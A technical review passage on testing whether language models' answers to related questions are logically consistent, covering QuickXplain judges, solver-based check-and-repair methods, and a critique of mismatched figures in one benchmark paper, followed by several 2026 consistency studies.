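QuickXplain treats the judge as a black box, so it works with a solver, a language model or any other source of verdicts. The verdicts must be monotone, which means, as *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) explains, that adding statements to an inconsistent set can never make it consistent. Logic guarantees this for a solver but not for a language model. A model might notice a conflict between two claims when it reads only those two, but miss it among 30 other claims, as GPT-4o often did with merged sets.

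If the model misses the conflict in the whole set, QXR stops after the first question and reports that nothing is wrong. A mistake in the middle of the search can instead make it return the wrong statements. If the model wrongly labels statements 3 and 4 in the train example as conflicting, QuickXplain discards statements 1 and 2 and returns 3 and 4 as the minimal conflict set. Deleting either one happens to fix the real problem, but a reader of the output would look for a contradiction between two compatible statements.

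The energy network can break the same requirement because it is trained to lower the energy of an inconsistent set when someone adds consistent statements. Adding enough of them could bring the energy below the threshold.

He and colleagues show that asking each question several times and taking the majority verdict reduces errors if the errors are independent. For a judge that is wrong 20% of the time, their formula guarantees an error rate below 1% with 27 repetitions. They warn that a model's errors may be systematic, in which case repetition doesn't help. In their experiments, they asked each question only once. They suggest using several different models as judges but didn't test this.

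### Judging a model's own answers

Nearly all of these tests measure how well a model judges statements that somebody else prepared. A model could do this very well and still contradict itself when it answers related questions separately.

Song and colleagues ran one test on a model's own answers. They asked GPT-4o related questions from WIQA, the dataset of cause-and-effect questions, such as whether more water on the ground makes the water cycle more intense, and whether less water does. GPT-4o answered each question separately, and a program labeled a group of answers consistent if they were all right or all wrong. It labeled only 51.1% of the groups consistent. GPT-4o and the energy network then each judged the groups.

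| | GPT-4o judging itself | Energy network |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent groups it judged correctly | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| Inconsistent groups it judged correctly | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| All groups | 59.9% | 68.7% |

GPT-4o missed about 60% of its own contradictions. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model under test may fail to detect when those mistakes contradict each other.

Both judges would also make GPT-4o look more consistent than it was. By the figures in the table, the energy network would call about 64% of the groups consistent, and GPT-4o would call about 70% of them consistent, when the true figure was 51%. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

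true share = (reported share − share of inconsistent groups passed) ÷ (share of consistent groups passed − share of inconsistent groups passed)

For the energy network, this is (0.640 − 0.452) ÷ (0.819 − 0.452), or about 0.51. The error rates have to come from labeled groups of the same kind, and labeling them still requires a rule for which answers fit together.

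## How consistent are recent models across sets of questions?

When GPT-4o answered related questions one at a time, only about half of its groups of answers were consistent. Salla and colleagues got similar figures from five open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. When these models answered questions about a case file directly, their answers could all be true together 46% to 56% of the time. A solver that checked and repaired the answers raised this to between 88% and 94%. But much of that rise follows from how the repair works, and some of the paper's figures conflict.

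### Answering from a case file

The benchmark has 390 case files, each a short list of facts and rules about something like a schedule or access permissions. Of these, 120 are about logical relations, 100 about times and capacities, and 80 about policies. The other 90 leave out facts that some questions depend on. For each question, the model decides whether the file proves a statement ("entailed"), disproves it ("contradicted"), or does neither ("unknown"). Three people with experience in formal logic labeled the correct answers.

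Salla and colleagues compared five methods:

- Direct: the model answers each question separately, with only the file in front of it.
- Chain of thought: the model writes out its reasoning before each answer.
- Majority vote: the model reasons through each question 20 times, and the most common answer wins.
- Check: after each answer, a solver tests whether the file and all the answers so far can hold together. If they can't, the new answer becomes "unknown".
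- Check and repair: the solver also returns a core, meaning a group of answers that can't all hold alongside the file. The model sees the core and proposes a new answer, and it may also withdraw earlier ones. After two failed attempts, the answer becomes "unknown".

The table shows scores averaged over the five models (DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B). RevisionCost is the average number of commitments that a repair changes.

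| Method | Accuracy | Satisfiable sets | RevisionCost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Chain of thought | 81% | 56% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Majority vote | 83% | 59% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Check | 79% | 84% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Check and repair | 82% | 91% | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The improvement from 56% to 94% reported in the abstract is for DeepSeek-R1 alone. DeepSeek-R1 was the most consistent of the five models both before and after repair, but its gain of 38 points is about average. Mixtral, the least consistent, went from 46% to 88%.

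Chain of thought raised the share of satisfiable sets by exactly four points for each of the five models, which is surprisingly uniform. Majority voting added about three more points and took more than twice as long as answering directly.

The solver's check accounts for 32 of the 39 points that full repair gained over direct answers. Letting the model try again without seeing the core added four points, and showing it the core added three more.

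### Mistakes that a satisfiable set can hide

The solver tests the answers together with the case file, so one wrong answer can make a set unsatisfiable. If the file proves that Rex is a dog and the model answers "contradicted", the set fails whatever its other answers are. The score therefore counts both conflicts between answers and conflicts with the file. Salla and colleagues conclude that many of the failures are contradictions between answers, but their figures don't separate the two. A tester could separate them by checking each answer individually against the file, then counting the sets that fail even though every answer passes.

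Including the file also limits which mistakes a satisfiable set can contain. If the file settles a statement, the opposite answer makes the set unsatisfiable. So if the labels and translations are right, every mistake in a satisfiable set is either an "unknown" where the file settles the question or a definite answer where the file leaves it open.

Repaired sets still contain many of these mistakes. After repair, 94% of DeepSeek-R1's sets were satisfiable, and it answered 85% of questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, about 44% of sets of five would be entirely right. With chain of thought alone, 60% of sets were satisfiable and, by the same estimate, about 41% would be entirely right. Repair removed most of the contradictions but probably did little for a user who needs every answer in a set to be right.

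### Did "unknown" produce the gain?

Salla and colleagues argue that their gains don't come from extra "unknown" answers, because the rate of those answers stayed between 16% and 19% with and without the solver. This would be good evidence, but it doesn't fit the rest of the paper.

The check changes a conflicting answer to "unknown". In the test that reports "unknown" rates, it raised DeepSeek-R1's share of satisfiable sets from 62% to 92%. Each set that became satisfiable should contain at least one changed answer. In 100 sets averaging 5.1 answers, that is at least 30 changes among 510 answers, so the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by about six points, but it rose only from 18% to 19%. The same calculation predicts a rise of about six points for Qwen2.5, but its share stayed at 17%.

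Both figures could be right if nearly as many answers moved out of "unknown" as into it. But the check gives no reason to change an answer of "unknown", which never causes a conflict. The published rates may instead count the model's answers before the check replaced them.

With full repair, the model can instead replace "entailed" with "contradicted", which leaves the number of "unknown" answers unchanged. But Salla and colleagues write that on the files with missing facts, checking and repair help mainly by turning overconfident answers into "unknown". In their worked example, a model first answers that two meetings can overlap and later that the room's capacity is respected, though the overlap would exceed that capacity. The repair changes the first answer to "unknown", or to "contradicted" if the file supports that.

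Changing an answer to "unknown" improves it only when the file leaves the question open. The check raised DeepSeek-R1's satisfiable sets by 30 points but its accuracy by only one, so if it made no other changes, at least a third of the answers it replaced were wrong afterward.

It is also unclear why the scores after repair aren't 100%. If an answer creates a conflict and the program falls back to "unknown", the set returns to its previous state, which was satisfiable. Repeating this after every answer should leave every final set satisfiable. The paper mentions one exception, for sets where the repair would have to withdraw more than three earlier answers. That could explain some of the failures after repair, but not why the check alone reached only 80% to 88%.

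### Figures that don't match

Salla and colleagues report DeepSeek-R1's results twice, once in the main test and once in a lighter test meant to cover eight models.

| Method | Accuracy | Satisfiable sets | RevisionCost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, main test | 80% | 56% | 1.9 |
| Direct, lighter test | 68% | 62% | 2.1 |
| Check, main test | 82% | 88% | 0.6 |
| Check, lighter test | 69% | 92% | 1.8 |
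| Check and repair, main test | 85% | 94% | 0.3 |
| Check and repair, lighter test | 71% | 97% | 0.8 |

The differences between the two tests are much larger than the effects of chain of thought, and the paper doesn't explain them. RevisionCost after the check is three times as high in one test as in the other, and Qwen2.5's accuracy is 79% in the main test but 65% in the lighter one. Scores from the lighter test are published only for these two models, not for the three that appear in it alone (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B).

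The paper's account of its labels is inconsistent too. It says a solver verified all of them, but then describes using the solver on a sample of 50 case files and relying on agreement between annotators for the other 340. The solver found no mistakes in the 50, which is compatible with mistakes in up to about 6% of files. Every file comes with a formal version, so running the solver on all of them should have been easy.

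The translation of answers into logic is a more serious weakness, because the solver works only from the translations. The text reports eight failures in a sample of 100 cases, 25 from each type of file, but the table reports 12 failures in 160 cases, 40 of each type. The table also lists 36 out of 40 as 91% in one row and shows different percentages for two rows with 37 out of 40.

On either count, between 7% and 8% of translations failed. If each case is one answer and failures are independent, about a third of sets contain at least one bad translation. Salla and colleagues report that each failure fell back to "unknown". Dropping an answer from a set can hide a real conflict but can never create one, so this fallback protects against false contradictions and can make sets look more consistent than they are. Their argument that it prevents false verdicts that a set is satisfiable is therefore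 wrong.

It's also unclear how many sets there were. The paper reports 2,450 sets from 390 files, or about 6.3 per file, but each file has only five to eight questions. Either the sets for a file share most of their questions, or 2,450 is the number of questions. If the scores come only from the tenth of the files kept for testing, they are based on 39 files. Even so, the difference between direct and repaired answers is far too large to be noise, but differences of two or three points between versions of the repair method could easily be due to chance, and the tables have no error bars.

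The paper describes a baseline in which the model sees its earlier questions and answers, as it would in an ordinary chat, but the main results don't include it. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how many of the contradictions would have disappeared if the model had seen its earlier answers.

### Compound facts and neighboring facts

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested models on facts from knowledge graphs. They combined simple facts using "not", "and" and "or", and checked whether a model's answer about the combination matched its answers about the parts. For example, a model that accepts "Paris is in France" and "Lyon is in France" should accept the two joined by "and". The models included Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4o, all from 2023 or 2024.

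Ghosh and colleagues score each compound fact separately, not whole sets, but these separate checks can be enough to show that a whole set is consistent. If the model has answered every simple fact once, no rules link the simple facts, and every compound fact passes, then the truth values the model chose for the simple facts also satisfy all the compound answers, so the whole set is satisfiable. This doesn't hold if the simple facts constrain one another, as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" do. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a model that is consistent but inaccurate.

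*Illusions of Confidence?* does give a single score to a group of answers, but it measures whether the answers are right. The group consists of a target fact and about eight related facts, which DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed and human experts checked. There are 2,000 such groups, split evenly between science, arts, social sciences and sport. The score multiplies two numbers:

score = share of right answers to the target question × geometric mean of the shares of right answers to the related questions

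Suppose a model always gets the target right, and gets three related questions right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time. Its score is then the geometric mean of those three rates, which is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.69. The ordinary average would be 0.73. If the model never gets one of the related questions right, its score is zero. The score doesn't use logical rules, so a model with a coherent but false picture of someone's life would also score zero.

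The score is useful for predicting how a model responds to misleading context. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, and compared the questions in the top and bottom 35% by score.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, high scores | Fall in accuracy, low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
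| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Repeating one question wouldn't have revealed this difference, since the model had answered all of these questions perfectly. Each group has between 161 and 250 questions, so the gap is probably real for all four models. Part of it may come from how well known the subjects are. A model trained on a lot of text about a mathematician is likely to answer related questions correctly and also to resist a false claim about him. Across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap showed no clear trend with size.

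*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's belief about one multiple-choice question stays consistent as the context grows, for example as the model adds steps of reasoning. It doesn't score sets of answers. Every option is correct by design, so a model can't do better just by being good at the task. Few other consistency tests remove the effect of ability in this way.

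Increasing model size alone did not improve consistency on this test. Further training on code and mathematical text did, but models with that training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistency of belief and surface consistency aren't necessarily linked.

### Scores from the second half of 2026

The closest thing to a set-level score for a newer model comes from a small test in *Time as Structure* (2026), a paper on legal documents. The researchers asked six questions about each of seven cases, including the date the claim was presented, the deadline, how many days late the claim was and whether it was in time. Four constraints link the answers. For example, a claim presented on 10 March with a deadline of 1 March must be nine days late.

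| Model | Questions | Contradictory cases | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | asked separately | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | in one request | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | asked separately | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | in one request | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | asked separately | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | in one request | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

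The totals vary because the researchers left out replies that their program couldn't read. Putting all the questions in one request removed every contradiction for GPT-5.4 and Gemma without a solver. It also made their verdicts slightly worse, though with only seven cases a difference of one or two means little. When a model can see its earlier answers, it can make later ones fit them, even if the earlier ones are wrong. The lack of a chat-style baseline in the case-file study therefore matters, because a solver that takes a model from 52% to 91% is less impressive if asking everything at once would do nearly as well.

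*Seeking in Space* (2026) reports how often 17 models, including Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol, break two consistency rules when they answer questions about a space they explore. One rule requires a model's comparison of two distances to match its own estimates of them, and the larger models almost never broke it. The other requires a model's answers about direction to agree. For example, if a lamp is to the left for someone standing at the chair and facing the door, it must be to the right for someone standing at the door and facing the chair. Proprietary models broke this rule 10% to 37% of the time when they chose their own route. Random answers would break it 75% of the time, and some of the small models did no better.

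When the models followed a route chosen for them, three of the best broke fewer than 2.5% of all the constraints. The researchers describe inconsistency as a symptom of error, noting that no constraint was broken when all the answers were right. Correct answers can never break a valid constraint, so it would be more informative to know how often wrong answers are consistent with each other, since a consistency check misses those errors.

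*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven models' probability estimates obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a supplier delivers late, an 80% chance that a project misses its deadline if the supplier is late, and a 20% chance that it misses the deadline if the supplier is on time. Its direct estimate of missing the deadline should then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. On average, two frontier models' direct estimates were within about two percentage points of the totals calculated this way. Within every model, estimates far from the calculated total had two to five times the error of coherent ones, so the check can flag unreliable answers when the truth is unknown.

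*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) finds larger failures, especially on negation and on the rule that something can't be in two places at once. On many examples, the models supported the constraint less than an uninformed baseline would. In all three model families tested, larger models often did worse than smaller ones on transitivity and simple implications.

A search found no satisfiability rates or repair distances for the newest frontier models, though some may exist. The violation rates for spatial questions come from small groups of linked questions, and the legal test covers seven cases, so neither shows how often a current frontier model's answers to dozens of related questions could all be true at once.
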